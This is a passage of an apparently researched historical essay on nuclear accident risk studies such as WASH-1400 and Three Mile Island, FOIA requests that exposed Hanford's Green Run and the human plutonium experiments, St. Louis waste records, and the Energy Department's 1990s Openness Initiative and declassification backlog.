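Rasmussen's team joined fault trees to event trees, which run forward in time. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Fault trees supply the probability at each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that accident, and adding up the results for every path that ends in a melted core gives the total chance of a meltdown. The team then estimated how much radioactivity would escape on each path, where the weather would carry it and how many people it would harm.

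Nearly 60 people worked on the project. It cost $3 million over three years, according to Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The team analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and the AEC published their draft, known as WASH-1400, in August 1974.

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 17,000 reactor-years, or about every 17 years with 1,000 reactors running. This was nearly 60 times the one-in-a-million rate that Rasmussen had given in May 1973, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because his covered only melts that would seriously harm people's health.

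Counting accidents could not have shown how often reactor cores melt, because a record with no melts was likely at very different rates. If cores melt once in 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of no melt in the 1,500 reactor-years on record in 1965 is e^(−1,500/17,000), or about 92 percent. If they melt once in a million reactor-years, the chance is 99.8 percent.

The causes were as surprising as the frequency. Reactor designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk. Bartel explains that small leaks are awkward because the pressure in the reactor stays high, so operators need high-pressure pumps, which deliver less water. After a large break, the pressure drops and low-pressure pumps can flood the core.

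The team expected most core melts to do far less damage outside the plant than many people had feared. The AEC had counted on both low consequences and a very low probability of accidents, but the findings supported only the low consequences.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) distributed the draft for comment on August 20, 1974, so outsiders could examine this study within weeks. A task force of the AEC's own regulatory staff sent Rasmussen its comments in December. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club had already submitted a joint critique by MIT physicist Henry Kendall and operations analyst Sidney Moglewer. They put the accident risk in the early 1980s at more than 400 times Rasmussen's figure (Gruss 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*).

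The AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version in October 1975. Much of the anger it aroused was about the executive summary, which had grown out of a section Ramey added to compare nuclear risks with everyday ones. Its charts compared reactor accidents with plane crashes, earthquakes and meteors, but did not show that Rasmussen's probabilities were highly uncertain, unlike the well-established rate of plane crashes.

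In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study and asked the NRC to have an independent group write a new summary. The NRC's chairman instead proposed a technical review, which turned out to be more thorough. Seven experts led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent a year on it. The NRC chose them, and one of them, Robert Budnitz, joined its staff in 1978, but their report that September was still critical of the study.

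The reviewers of Rasmussen's study endorsed its method and recommended that regulators use it. But they called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to "the invention and use of wrong statistical methods." Rasmussen's team had analyzed only reactors running at full power, had not adequately treated fires, earthquakes and human error, and had overestimated how well evacuations would work. According to Budnitz, the team had also understated the uncertainty in its results "by a good deal."

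In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It still saw value in the methods, but newspapers reported that it had repudiated the study. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen and later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff."

Two months later, on March 28, pumps stopped in the cooling system of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An unauthorized maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Water escaped through the valve. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

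The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. Rasmussen's team had identified this type of accident, and the public had been able to read about it for more than four years. The team had not predicted the exact sequence, and its model of Surry, a plant by a different manufacturer, did not include operators turning off the pumps they needed. The Lewis group had also warned, six months before the accident, that regulators were neglecting small leaks and human errors. Publication was not enough to prevent the accident because somebody still had to turn the finding into training, instruments and rules, and the NRC began much of that work only afterward.

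### How much the release caused

The dates give little support for linking Cherry's threat to the lessons of Three Mile Island. Rasmussen had been working on his study for more than a year when the AEC decided to release the update, so the release cannot have caused the study.

Environmental law did more than the study's release to move the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) toward risk assessment. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its assessments because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million. In 1971, in the Calvert Cliffs case, a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards. Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment, who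 were more open to risk assessment.

Rivalry between agencies added to the pressure. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving out Class 9 accidents, and by early 1973 it was preparing its own risk study. In March the President's Council on Environmental Quality relayed the complaint that AEC officials called such accidents incredible and "should tell the world why they think so." The hearings on emergency cooling had made it hard for the AEC to answer by citing its own staff's opinion.

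The release therefore played a narrower role, in the decision to include consequences. Even in that decision, Rasmussen's reassuring estimate may have influenced Ramey more than Cherry did, and the Environmental Protection Agency might have forced the issue later. The finding about small leaks probably owed the least to the release, because it came from the fault trees, and the commissioners had approved work on probabilities before they settled their dispute over consequences.

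The effect on public debate was mixed as well. In *Nuclear Power Plant Risks*, a column from late 1973, Nader used the worst case much as Szawlewicz had feared in 1965, warning of a meltdown that would contaminate "an area the size of Pennsylvania" without discussing its probability. Budnitz later recalled that opponents of nuclear power could not believe Rasmussen's lower consequences because they had come to expect such damage from every core melt. But the update reinforced a fear that was already widespread. The 1957 study had by then been public for 16 years, and Time magazine thought that it had "probably caused more disaffection with nuclear power plants" than any other argument.

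The release came too late to affect the decision to build many reactors. In the eight years before the release, the AEC approved construction of large plants at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, and in November 1969 it issued the construction permit for Three Mile Island Unit 2. Nader counted 39 plants in operation by late 1973.

One of the last cases was Midland, a two-reactor plant in Michigan, where an AEC licensing board authorized construction on December 14, 1972. Cherry, who represented the opponents, accused the board of bias in his January 1973 *Affidavit of Myron M. Cherry in Support of Motion to Recall*. He quoted one of its members, a Dr. Goodman, as saying that the AEC licensed a plant only when convinced that the probability of an extreme accident was small enough. Cherry could have used the 1965 ceiling of one in 500 at the hearings, but the drafts had not yet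 been released.

He had them by February 1974, when construction at Midland was less than 2 percent complete and stopping it would have cost comparatively little. Yet he did not mention the accident study in his letter asking the AEC to reconsider the permits, Jenner & Block's *Midland Nuclear Power Plant* (1974). He argued instead that a new contract with the plant's main customer, Dow Chemical, had changed the balance of costs and benefits. One letter is little evidence of his wider strategy, but the omission makes sense because the AEC still excluded Class 9 accidents from that balance. It had begun stating in its environmental reviews that Rasmussen's study would deal with them.

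Other licensing reviews continued. The AEC's expert safety panel reported on Rancho Seco in September 1973, Donald C. Cook in October and Catawba in November, according to the NRC's list of the panel's reports.

The 1973 release did not stop regulators from withholding worst-case figures. In 1981 Sandia National Laboratories finished a new study of accident consequences for the NRC, which estimated up to 100,000 early deaths in the worst case. According to WISE, the NRC did not publish the study at first, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, working with Representative Edward Markey and a House committee, forced the agency to disclose the findings in 1982.

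## Records opened by reporters and people living near weapons plants

Unlike the lawyers and scientists who had fought to obtain the reactor accident studies, people living near nuclear weapons plants rarely knew which reports existed when they turned to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). They had never seen the titles of the reports on what the plants had released or buried. Those who did find the reports usually began with a tip or a footnote, and their searches took years.

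### Hanford and the Green Run

In October 1983 the Reagan administration restarted PUREX, a Hanford factory that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The next year a woman who said she was an engineer there called Karen Dorn Steele, a newspaper reporter in Spokane, 115 miles to the northeast, and told her that the plant was unsafe. Dorn Steele recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Karen Dorn Steele's Interview* (2019) that when they met in a motel, the woman showed her security clearance and told her to look for reports called "MUFs," for "materials unaccounted for," in this case 40 kilograms of plutonium. Dorn Steele had never heard the term, and without it she could hardly have described the reports in her first FOIA request. She got them, and the FBI sent a man to ask her editor why she was interested in missing plutonium.

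Dorn Steele's next lead came from Tom Bailie, who farmed across the Columbia River from Hanford. Her editors distrusted his stories of dead sheep, so she first found public documents showing that accidents at the plant had affected his community. In 1985 he drove her around to meet his neighbors. One couple had marked local cancers and heart attacks on a map. Other farmers remembered lambs born mummified in the early 1960s, and men in white suits walking the fields with Geiger counters. The map gave Dorn Steele a reason to ask what the plant had released, but it could not show that Hanford had made anyone ill, since cancer and heart attacks are common and nobody had compared the area with another.

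In The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission*, a reporter recalls Hanford's top radiological safety officer, Don Elle, telling her that the Department of Energy "hasn't done offsite studies." He may have meant studies of people's health, because Hanford's staff had measured contamination on nearby farms. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments quotes Karl Herde, a biologist who toured farms along the Yakima River in 1946 posing as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture." Two security agents helped him pretend to be testing a new way to judge the health of livestock. He held his instrument over the animals' thyroids, where radioactive iodine collects, while the farmers were looking elsewhere.

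Dorn Steele published her story on the "downwinders" in July 1985 and, according to the National Park Service, filed a FOIA request for Hanford's records later that year. Newspapers in Seattle and Portland, the states of Washington and Oregon, Native American tribes, and the Hanford Education Action League, a citizens' group in Spokane, were also pressing for documents. In Spokane Public Radio's *A walk for peace morphs into a search for Hanford's nuclear truths* (2025), the league's researcher, Jim Thomas, credits Dorn Steele, Bob Alvarez, an environmentalist in Washington, D.C., and others with teaching the group how to file a request.

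After a long internal debate, the department gave way early in 1986 and released the first 19,000 pages. The Spokesman-Review reports the same count but dates the department's agreement to March, not February. A law firm's archive, Archives West's *Hanford Litigation Office records, approximately 1950-2015*, lists about 40,000 documents for 1986. That many documents could not fit into 19,000 pages, so its figure may include later releases. Thousands more pages followed, some only after the newspaper's lawyers went to court.

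The pages showed that Hanford's stacks had released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The Three Mile Island accident released 15 to 24 curies. Most of Hanford's iodine escaped during ordinary production, especially in the first years, when the plant had no filters.

Two routine reports by Hanford's radiation safety staff also mentioned a production run with "green" fuel, meaning fuel fresh from the reactor. This was the Green Run of December 2–3, 1949. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off, but Hanford's normal emissions were too faint to follow from the air. Operators therefore dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a quarter of it remained after 16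 days, compared with about 0.04 percent after 90. They also left off the scrubbers, which normally caught an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. By this arithmetic, the two changes raised the iodine escaping from a batch of fuel about 6,000-fold.

The Green Run released about 7,800 curies of iodine, roughly twice what its planners had predicted, according to the GAO. A later recalculation put the release at 11,000 curies. The weather was poor, and the cloud hung over the area for days. Nobody warned the residents. The release equaled only about 1 percent of the iodine that Hanford emitted in its peak years, 1945 to 1947, but it shocked people more than the routine releases did, probably because it was deliberate. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments judged that its health risk had been negligible compared with that of Hanford's other releases, but that some citizens had lost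 trust in the government because of the secrecy.

The routine reports led requesters to ask for the report on the Air Force test. The sections opened in 1991 referred to "previous tests" and cited another document. The Hanford Education Action League, in Washington State, requested that document too and received most of it in August 1992, according to WISE's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992). The document, an April 1949 report from the Oak Ridge weapons complex in Tennessee, recommended repeating an unsuccessful detection flight at Hanford with the filters disconnected. It also disclosed that Oak Ridge released 1,300 curies of iodine each time it dissolved fuel. The department's Oak Ridge office refused to release the report locally, although anyone could read it in Washington.

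Persistent requests for records could not settle every question about the Green Run. The GAO found that two officials who had run the test disagreed about whether Hanford's contractor or the Air Force had decided to go ahead in bad weather. Several passages also stayed classified, so people could still suspect that the test had been an experiment on humans. GAO staff with clearances read those passages and found nothing to support this, but requesters could not check that for themselves.

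Other findings about Hanford came from papers that were already public. John Glenn's Senate committee, which disclosed Hanford's particle emissions in 1989, also reported that officials had seen nothing to gain by telling the public. Its staff had combined interviews with documents that the government had released "one by one," according to Smith's *40s Plutonium Emissions Concealed* (1989) in *The Washington Post*. A department spokeswoman replied that Glenn's report "does not bring forward new facts." She had a point about the individual documents, but nobody had put them together before. Similarly, the department had conducted numerous studies over 20 years on how radioactive materials moved through groundwater without coordinating them, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1988).

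The 1986 release also led to new research. That year, a panel that the Centers for Disease Control had formed to evaluate the documents recommended estimating residents' radiation doses and considering a study of their thyroids, according to CDC's *HTDS Guide*.

### Three disclosures that faded

News of the plutonium injections came out several times before it attracted wide attention. Doctors had injected 18 patients between 1945 and 1947, choosing people they expected to live less than ten years. Seven lived longer than that, five of them for more than 20 years.

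The government knew who at least some of them were. In 1973 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago began studying the survivors without telling them why. According to a laboratory memo from December 1972, outside the research center "we will never use the word plutonium in regard to these cases." After an internal investigation in 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked the doctors of the four living patients to inform them, and three patients learned what had happened. These details come from the 1986 congressional report, which the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power published with a press release, *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986).

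The first news story about the injections appeared in February 1976, when Arthur Kranish, who edited the newsletter *Science Trends*, found a passage about them in a study done for the AEC and printed it at once. *Newsweek* and the news agency UPI followed up, and then coverage stopped, according to *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994), a history of the coverage published in the *American Journalism Review*. In 1981 Howard Rosenberg reported in *Mother Jones* on a different experiment, in which doctors at Oak Ridge had exposed at least 89 cancer patients to large doses of radiation. He had spent 18 months reading thousands of pages obtained through FOIA before writing the article. Press attention lasted a day or two. Representative Al Gore held a hearing, and his subcommittee later concluded that the doctors could not be held responsible.

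Rosenberg shared his material with Alvarez, who took his own findings to Representative Richard Ottinger, the chairman of the House energy subcommittee. In June 1984 Ottinger asked the Department of Energy for a list of experiments on people. The department sent summaries in September and more material in January 1985. Edward Markey, who had succeeded Ottinger by then, sent four more rounds of questions over the next 14 months.

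Markey's staff published *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* in October 1986. The report described 31 experiments on about 695 people. For example, researchers had x-rayed the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington, and had given 20 elderly people in Massachusetts radium or thorium by mouth or injection. The staff accepted that some of the radiation exposures in the department's files were genuine medical treatment, but objected to experiments that offered subjects little or no benefit. Markey urged the department to identify the subjects, study their health and compensate them. But the report listed the experiments by category and number and named no patients.

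The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times printed a short wire-service story on inside pages, and The Washington Post ignored the report. Puchalla collected several explanations for the limited coverage. Markey had released a batch of reports shortly before an election, and reporters thought he sought publicity. Some of the material was old. Alvarez believed that during the Cold War journalists worried about hindering the arms program. Markey himself said that a reporter who called ten administration sources would hear from nine that the story was not big, and that if the agency planned no action, there was nothing further to write.

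### How a reporter found the patients

In 1987 Eileen Welsome of the Albuquerque Tribune was reading declassified papers about an Air Force dump for irradiated animals when she noticed a footnote about a plutonium experiment on people. She didn't know about the earlier stories. Her editors reminded her that she covered neighborhoods, so she began the research in her own time. It took her a year to find a reference to Markey's report in a database. Her first FOIA request, in 1989, produced three thin documents. The paper appealed without success, and she shelved the project for more than two years.

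In July 1992 Loretta Garrison, a lawyer for the chain that owned the Tribune, took over the requests. She told The Texas Observer (*Admission Stirs Action*, 1994) that she asked for particular letters by date, sender and recipient so that the department could not call the request ambiguous. She could do this only because Welsome already had documents that mentioned others. Requests are harder to refuse when the requester knows more, so people just starting a search are at a serious disadvantage.

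The documents gave patients code names, so Welsome had to work out who they were. To identify CAL-3, she telephoned the city hall in Italy, Texas, and asked about an elderly Black man whose left leg had been amputated. The staff told her it had to be Elmer Allen, The Texas Observer reports. Doctors had injected him in 1947. He later said he had received plutonium in a secret experiment, and for this he "was declared paranoid," according to The Seattle Times' *Traced* (1993).

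The Tribune published Welsome's 44-page series over three days from November 15, 1993. She identified five of the 18 patients, all of them dead. The national press gave the story hardly more attention than it had in 1986. The New York Times ran an agency story on page 30, and The Washington Post ran nothing.

Three weeks later, on December 7, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary held a press conference about declassifying her department's records. Her chief of staff, Dan Reicher, a former antinuclear activist, had shown her the series, and she briefly acknowledged the experiments. The Tribune's Washington correspondent pressed her for more, and other reporters began to listen. Within days the injections were on the evening news and front pages.

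The bigger difference from 1986 was not the patients' names, which Welsome had added, but the response of O'Leary, the head of the responsible department. She confirmed the story and promised to act, so reporters who called the agency were no longer told that there was nothing to it. The series had included the names and had still been fading for three weeks. The end of the Cold War made it easier for O'Leary to respond as she did, but the series still mattered. She had planned the event around declassification and secret nuclear tests, and without the series she might not have mentioned the patients, and the correspondent would not have been there to ask. The names also allowed the patients' families to find out, which front-page coverage alone could not have done.

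### St. Louis and its nuclear waste

In St. Louis, reporters assembled a much larger file about a hazard many residents already knew about. Mallinckrodt Chemical Works had processed uranium there for the first atomic bombs, and its waste sat for years near Coldwater Creek, where suburban children played. The activist Kay Drey had documented much of this history in the 1970s, and the St. Louis Post-Dispatch published a seven-part series on it in 1989.

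In 2015 and 2016 Lucas Hixson, a nuclear researcher, worked with a law firm to ask several agencies for their records on the creek and on the West Lake Landfill. He received more than 29,000 pages in batches between 2017 and 2020. He picked out several hundred documents and shared them with local groups. Reporters from The Missouri Independent, The Associated Press and MuckRock, a nonprofit newsroom specializing in public records, did not want to rely on his selection, so they requested the complete sets again, as MuckRock's *Read the thousands of documents journalists used* describes. They then spent six months labeling the documents, arranging them on a timeline and asking scientists to reinterpret the old measurements.

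The reporters published their findings in July 2023. A 1949 Mallinckrodt memo described highly radioactive residue in decaying steel drums near the creek. The company had decided that moving the residue into new containers would be too dangerous for its workers, and considered pollution of the creek less urgent. Over the following decades, officials repeatedly called the contamination "slight" or "minimal." The Associated Press's *How America's Push for the Atomic Bomb Spawned Enduring Radioactive Waste Problems* (2023) describes "nonchalance and indifference" to the risks.

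The files on the landfill were more revealing because they included a draft letter. In 1973 the Cotter Corporation, which had bought leftover waste, mixed 8,900 tons of it with contaminated soil and dumped it illegally at West Lake. AEC inspectors found out in April 1974. According to MuckRock, the AEC drafted a letter ordering Cotter to study the health and environmental consequences and propose solutions, but somebody cut that order from the final version without explanation. The final letter alone would not have revealed that the AEC had considered such an order.

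The documents are much stronger evidence of what officials knew than of how many people the waste harmed. A federal study in 2019 found elevated rates of several cancers in the area, but such rates do not establish their cause. Scientists the reporters consulted also disagreed. Kristin Shrader-Frechette of the University of Notre Dame called radiation levels measured near the creek in 1976 "deadly," while Lee Sobotka of Washington University thought current health risks were low. The reporters wrote that the data did not suggest a current public health threat.

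Federal agencies were wrong about how far the waste extended in the landfill. In 1977 a helicopter survey found radioactivity in two areas, but such surveys can miss waste that is deeply buried or covered by vegetation. Federal officials treated those two areas as the full extent of the problem for more than 40 years, even though state officials warned them in 1980 and 1997 that it might be larger. In May 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged, based on new sampling, that waste was spread throughout the site. The reporters cannot take credit for this admission, which came two months before their investigation appeared. The agency maintained that the health risk was unchanged.

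Lawmakers of both parties reacted immediately to the series, and Senator Josh Hawley promised to seek money for sick residents, MuckRock reported. Congress extended a federal compensation program to parts of the St. Louis area in July 2025. The reporters also found, later in 2023, that lakes near a former uranium plant at Weldon Spring had no signs warning visitors about contamination that the government had known of since at least the 1980s, according to News From The States. State officials had repeatedly said the levels were too low to require signs.

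### Burden and privacy

Agencies have reasonable complaints about searches like these. When reporters wanted the experiment files quickly in 1994, a Department of Energy spokeswoman asked for patience because "a lot of the material is still being located." The GAO had also lacked complete government records of radiation releases, so its staff turned to private archives and interviews and warned that they might have missed some releases. Officials also have to screen every page, important or not, and many of Hixson's 29,000 pages were duplicates or routine paperwork.

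The department's dispute with Garrison is harder to attribute to workload. After she established that the department held the patients' original medical records, it argued that they might not be "agency records" and that the newspaper might therefore have no right to them. It ordered the files sent to headquarters only after the story became national news. According to The Texas Observer, Allen's records were in the department's Washington office when his daughter, Elmerine Whitfield, told a House panel that her family wanted them.

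Privacy is a better argument for withholding such files. FOIA lets agencies withhold medical records if releasing them would clearly invade someone's privacy without justification, and the patients had not agreed to appear in a newspaper. But removing their names did little to protect them, as Welsome's call to Italy, Texas, showed. It also hid the facts from families who did not know there was anything to ask for. The department could have told them privately, much as Markey had proposed in 1986, without publishing any names.

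All these searches depended on people who could wait. Dorn Steele, Welsome and Hixson had lawyers, and Welsome's search had stalled at three documents until hers stepped in. Delay remains a problem at Hanford. Columbia Riverkeeper, an environmental group, asked the department for records about the site in June 2024. Cary reported in *'Kept in the dark.' Group sues feds* that a year later the group still had no final decision on whether the department would comply, and had asked a federal judge to order the department to begin by searching for the records.

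## The Energy Department's Openness Initiative and its partial reversal

At the press conference on December 7, 1993 where she acknowledged the plutonium injections, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary spent most of her time on other Cold War secrets. She disclosed that the United States had carried out 204 unannounced nuclear tests, about a fifth of the tests she counted. All were underground, between 1963 and 1990, and 36 of them leaked radioactive particles into the air, apparently without lasting damage, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993). O'Leary also disclosed that the Department of Energy was holding 33.5 metric tons of plutonium.

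Until then, outsiders had mostly obtained the department's records by pressing for particular ones. O'Leary promised that the department would review its own files and release whatever no longer needed protection. This program became known as the Openness Initiative.

The Energy Department's motives for the initiative were partly self-interested. O'Leary's *Openness* (1993), the published text of her remarks, mentions a 1992 survey in which only Congress inspired less trust than the department's headquarters. In its guide to the program, the Department of Energy (1997) explained that without public trust its essential missions were in danger of "being terminated outright." The idea predated O'Leary's tenure, since department staff had concluded in August 1992 that they could declassify much of what they were protecting.

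The department made two more large releases, in June 1994 and February 1996. By September 1996, it had disclosed that the country had produced 994 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, and that Hanford had made 67.4 metric tons of plutonium and the Savannah River plant in South Carolina 36.1 metric tons (Schwartz, *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data*, 1996).

### How the department declassified a record

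The department had to decide that a subject was no longer secret before it could declassify documents about it. The process went as follows:

1. Officials decide that a type of information, such as Hanford's plutonium output, no longer needs protection. The Defense Department has to agree if the information concerns the military use of weapons, such as their numbers and locations. Such information is called Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name, because it is still classified.
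2. Officials rewrite the classification guides, which list what reviewers must keep secret.
3. Two trained reviewers check each document against the guides.
4. The department lists the declassified documents in a public index and sends copies to reading rooms.

Rewriting the guides was a large job in itself. There were more than 50 at headquarters and about 800 at individual sites, according to the Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (1997). The department had asked the panel, which included scientists, lawyers and former officials, to assess the program.

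O'Leary started the Fundamental Classification Policy Review in early 1995 to decide which subjects to open. Albert Narath, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, led dozens of weapons experts through the rules, asking whether each piece of information would help another country or a terrorist group build a bomb. Nobody had reviewed the rules so broadly since 1946. The experts recommended opening more than 100 technical areas, although the panel had expected such insiders to be cautious. The Energy and Defense Departments agreed on about 70 of these in December 1997. By the end of 2000, the Energy Department had fully carried out 45 of 72 recommended declassifications and approved another 18, according to its *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001).

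O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, signed a regulation in December 1997 that turned much of the program into binding rules, and it was published the following month. It requires the department to review its Restricted Data periodically, taking public interest into account, and to publish an annual report. It also lets anyone complain about a classification policy, though nobody did in 2000. The Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997) explains that officials wanted a regulation because it would make openness harder to abandon. The regulation could help restrain a less enthusiastic secretary, but Congress could still override it by passing a law.

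OpenNet, the public index, was an online database that listed more than 275,000 documents by January 1997. At first it gave only each document's subject and location. In December 1997 the department added full images of 270,000 pages from Hanford, which roughly doubled the number of declassified pages available through the database.

### Why the backlog would take decades

O'Leary told reporters that 32 million pages were waiting for review, in a stack three miles high. That makes each page about six thousandths of an inch thick, slightly more than office paper, so she evidently meant pages and not whole documents. But her figure can only have covered part of the classified files. In 1995 a committee of the National Academies reported the department's own estimate of about 280 million pages, which the committee considered very uncertain. Reviewing them by standard methods would take almost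 9,000 person-years.

The department had few people to review its records. In *Will O'Leary Legacy Last?*, a 1998 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Weeks reports that the declassification staff had shrunk from about 130 in 1993 to 87. From 1994 to 1996 they reviewed more than 11 million pages, while the department created about 2.6 million new classified ones. In fiscal 1996, their best year, they reviewed 6.2 million pages and opened 3.5 million.

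| Pages to review | Assumed pace | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 6.2 million pages a year, as in fiscal 1996 | 5 |
| 280 million | 6.2 million pages a year, as in fiscal 1996 | 45 |
| 280 million | 1994–96 average, minus newly classified pages | 100 |
| 280 million | 87 reviewers at the standard rate | 103 |

At the standard rate, 87 people would review only 2.7 million pages a year, less than half of what the department reviewed in 1996. Either the reviewers were working much faster than the committee assumed, or the figure of 87 leaves out contractors' staff at the plants. Even by the 45-year estimate, the work would have lasted until around 2040.

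Part of the trouble was that declassification had no budget of its own, although the classification system cost the department nearly $100 million a year. Each site paid for declassification out of overhead, where it competed with everything else the site had to do. Most field offices drew up plans for a large-scale review of old records, but only a few found the money to begin in earnest. Congress had set up a research program in 1994 to develop software that could do the first of the two reviews, but participants in a Harvard workshop five years later called the program minuscule compared with the need.

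The Openness Advisory Panel thought the department should choose which records to review first based on public demand, and should help people ask for the right ones. One field office had found that searching for a document by title cost about $200, while answering a broad request for everything on a topic cost nearly $14,000. Good indexes would therefore save the department money and help people like Eileen Welsome, who had begun with little more than a footnote.

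### Stockpile facts and hazard facts

Most of what O'Leary released was about the arsenal. Schwartz, who directed a study of nuclear weapons at the Brookings Institution, listed 20 sets of facts and documents, including the number of warheads, their total explosive power and the supply of material for making more. Only four plainly concern danger to people: mercury losses at Oak Ridge, releases of tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) at Savannah River, two fires at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, and the human radiation experiments. Even these disclosures sometimes added little. The department had never classified the total amount of tritium that Savannah River released, so the new figures showed residents which buildings it came from but did not reveal a larger total.

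Yet secrecy about the stockpile can also keep hazards secret. When the department put the Hanford pages online, it explained that many had been secret because readers could have used them to estimate how much plutonium the plant made. For instance, Hanford's iodine escaped when workers dissolved reactor fuel, so anyone who knew how much escaped from each ton of fuel could have estimated the plant's output from its iodine releases. This reason for secrecy disappeared once O'Leary had disclosed the output.

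The Hanford pages included a 1953 analysis of radioactive particles found outside the site in larger amounts than expected, and a 1962 study of whether to build an artificial lake for contaminated reactor water. The study concluded that the lake was not justified and that discharging the water directly into the Columbia River was cheaper. Thirty-five years later, an outside engineer could check that comparison. Most of the collection was less relevant to residents. Nearly 40 percent of the documents dealt with running the reactors, and about 20 percent with producing nuclear material.

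Oak Ridge's mercury is another case in which a production figure helped people assess a hazard. Workers used mercury there to make lithium for nuclear weapons, and O'Leary released the total amount so that investigators could compare it with the losses. She then told reporters that three quarters of a million tons had escaped into a local stream. The department's guide gives the loss as about 750,000 pounds. Readers could not easily have caught the mistake without the total, which Schwartz puts at 24 million pounds, or 12,000 tons. O'Leary's figure was therefore impossible, and the true loss was about 3 percent of the mercury used.

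The disclosures about nuclear tests were harder for the public to use. A family downwind could not work out its dose just from knowing that 36 secret tests had leaked, because the dose also depended on how much radioactive material escaped on which day and where the wind took it. The department's full list of tests, published in December 1994, gave dates and locations, but for some tests it gave only a range for the yield, the size of the explosion. In December 1997 the department released exact yields for 11 more tests, three of which had leaked. It suggested that residents might have more confidence in fallout estimates that used these yields.

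### Unclassified but still out of reach

The department had also adopted a policy that information about the environment, safety and health was unclassified. The 1998 regulation forbids officials to classify information that deals solely with those subjects. But many of the records that mattered to Hanford's neighbors dealt with production as well as releases into the environment. In the department's large-scale review, reviewers passed or failed each document as a whole instead of blacking out the secret parts and releasing the rest, so one paragraph about plutonium output could keep an entire report on contamination closed.

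By 1997, according to the Openness Advisory Panel, virtually all information on environmental, safety and health matters was unclassified, but much of it was in files that nobody could search. The department had about 6.75 billion pages, of which fewer than 5 percent were classified. It had inventoried over 90 percent of its records, but only in general terms. The panel compared this to a grocery store's inventory that lists 10,000 cans of soup but doesn't show where any particular can is.

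A lawsuit over contamination from Rocky Flats shows how expensive declassification review could be. The plaintiffs asked for records on missing nuclear material. In December 1995 the department estimated that it would have to review 11,000 pages. By February the estimate was 670,000, and the plant's contractor had found another 1,500 reels of microfilm. The department doubled its reviewers on the case from 14 to 28 but still missed the court's deadline. The judge held it in contempt, and the plaintiffs suspected that it had known about the extra records all along. The department spent millions of dollars on the review, and the plaintiffs eventually agreed that the small amount of material it could declassify was of little relevance.

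The National Academies' committee was more concerned with incentives. Officials seldom suffer for keeping a harmless paper secret, but they cannot take back a real secret once they release it. The committee wanted the department to put the burden of proof on whoever argued for classification and to consider openness when evaluating employees. These proposals were sensible, but they would not have helped reviewers read documents any faster.

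### Release by a fixed date

A government can avoid much of this work by opening records on a set date unless an official acts to keep them closed. Britain released its full report on the Windscale fire this way. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire on the coast of northwest England and released radioactive iodine. Sir William Penney, who had led the work on Britain's first atomic bomb, completed an inquiry within weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a shortened account and withheld the full report, partly because he feared it would discourage Congress from sharing nuclear technology with Britain. The full text came out in January 1988, under a rule that opened most government records after 30 years.

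Britain released the Penney report in 1988 on a fixed date, so nobody had to discover its title or threaten a lawsuit to get it. Fixed dates are most useful for records that no outsider knows about. The wait was somewhat shorter than for the first documents on Hanford's Green Run, but almost four times as long as for the Atomic Energy Commission's 1965 accident study. By 1988, both Windscale reactors had been shut for 30 years, so the report could no longer influence how Britain ran them.

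President Clinton introduced a similar rule in 1995 with Executive Order 12958. Most historically valuable records would lose their classification after 25 years, even if no one had reviewed them, though agencies had five years to find and exempt the most sensitive. Aftergood (2000) reports in *Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy* that agencies had declassified 600 million pages under the order by the fall of 1998. Aftergood ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists and was one of the initiative's main defenders.

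Clinton's rule did not cover Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret from its creation. An American report on a fire like the one at Windscale, in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons, would probably have contained some and so had no set opening date. The order also slowed the review of nuclear records, because in 1995 the Department of Energy shifted its large-scale review to other kinds of secrets to meet the new requirement. It returned to nuclear records in August 1996, this time giving priority to those on the environment, safety and health.

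### Opposition and the re-review laws

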